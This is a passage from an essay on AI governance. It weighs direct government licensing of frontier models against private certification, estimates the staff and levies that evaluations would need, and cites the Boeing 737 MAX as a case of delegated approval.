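A public regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by licensing frontier models directly. No customer, insurer or shareholder would have to ask for a certificate, and a developer couldn't replace a strict regulator with a lenient one. The regulator could also refuse a licence because the evidence was inadequate, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. A coalition of consumer, child-advocacy and technology-policy groups made a similar argument against the first version of SB 813, telling the senate committee that lawmakers should simply regulate AI developers like the makers of other products that can cause substantial harm.

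This is practical because there are few frontier developers. Quarterly METR-style reviews of ten questions at five developers would take about 130 full-time people, a small office by government standards. A yearly levy of $20 million on each developer would provide about $770,000 per person, enough to compete with AI companies' salaries if the government allowed such high pay.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can keep up with AI, and requiring a licence would still leave regulators without a standard to apply. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of accidents, but a frontier AI regulator would have to judge dangers that haven't yet occurred. It might refuse safe models out of caution or approve risky ones under political pressure, particularly if the government wanted those models for its armed forces or feared falling behind another country.

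Licensing can also become private certification in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei offered as a model, let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

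A regulator that lacks expertise can still choose the evaluator instead of the developer. It could collect the levy, assign an outside team to each developer and have a second team repeat some of the work, as in Gujarat. Evaluators like METR would then have a paying client that wasn't a developer, and a developer would need the regulator's permission to drop a check partway through.
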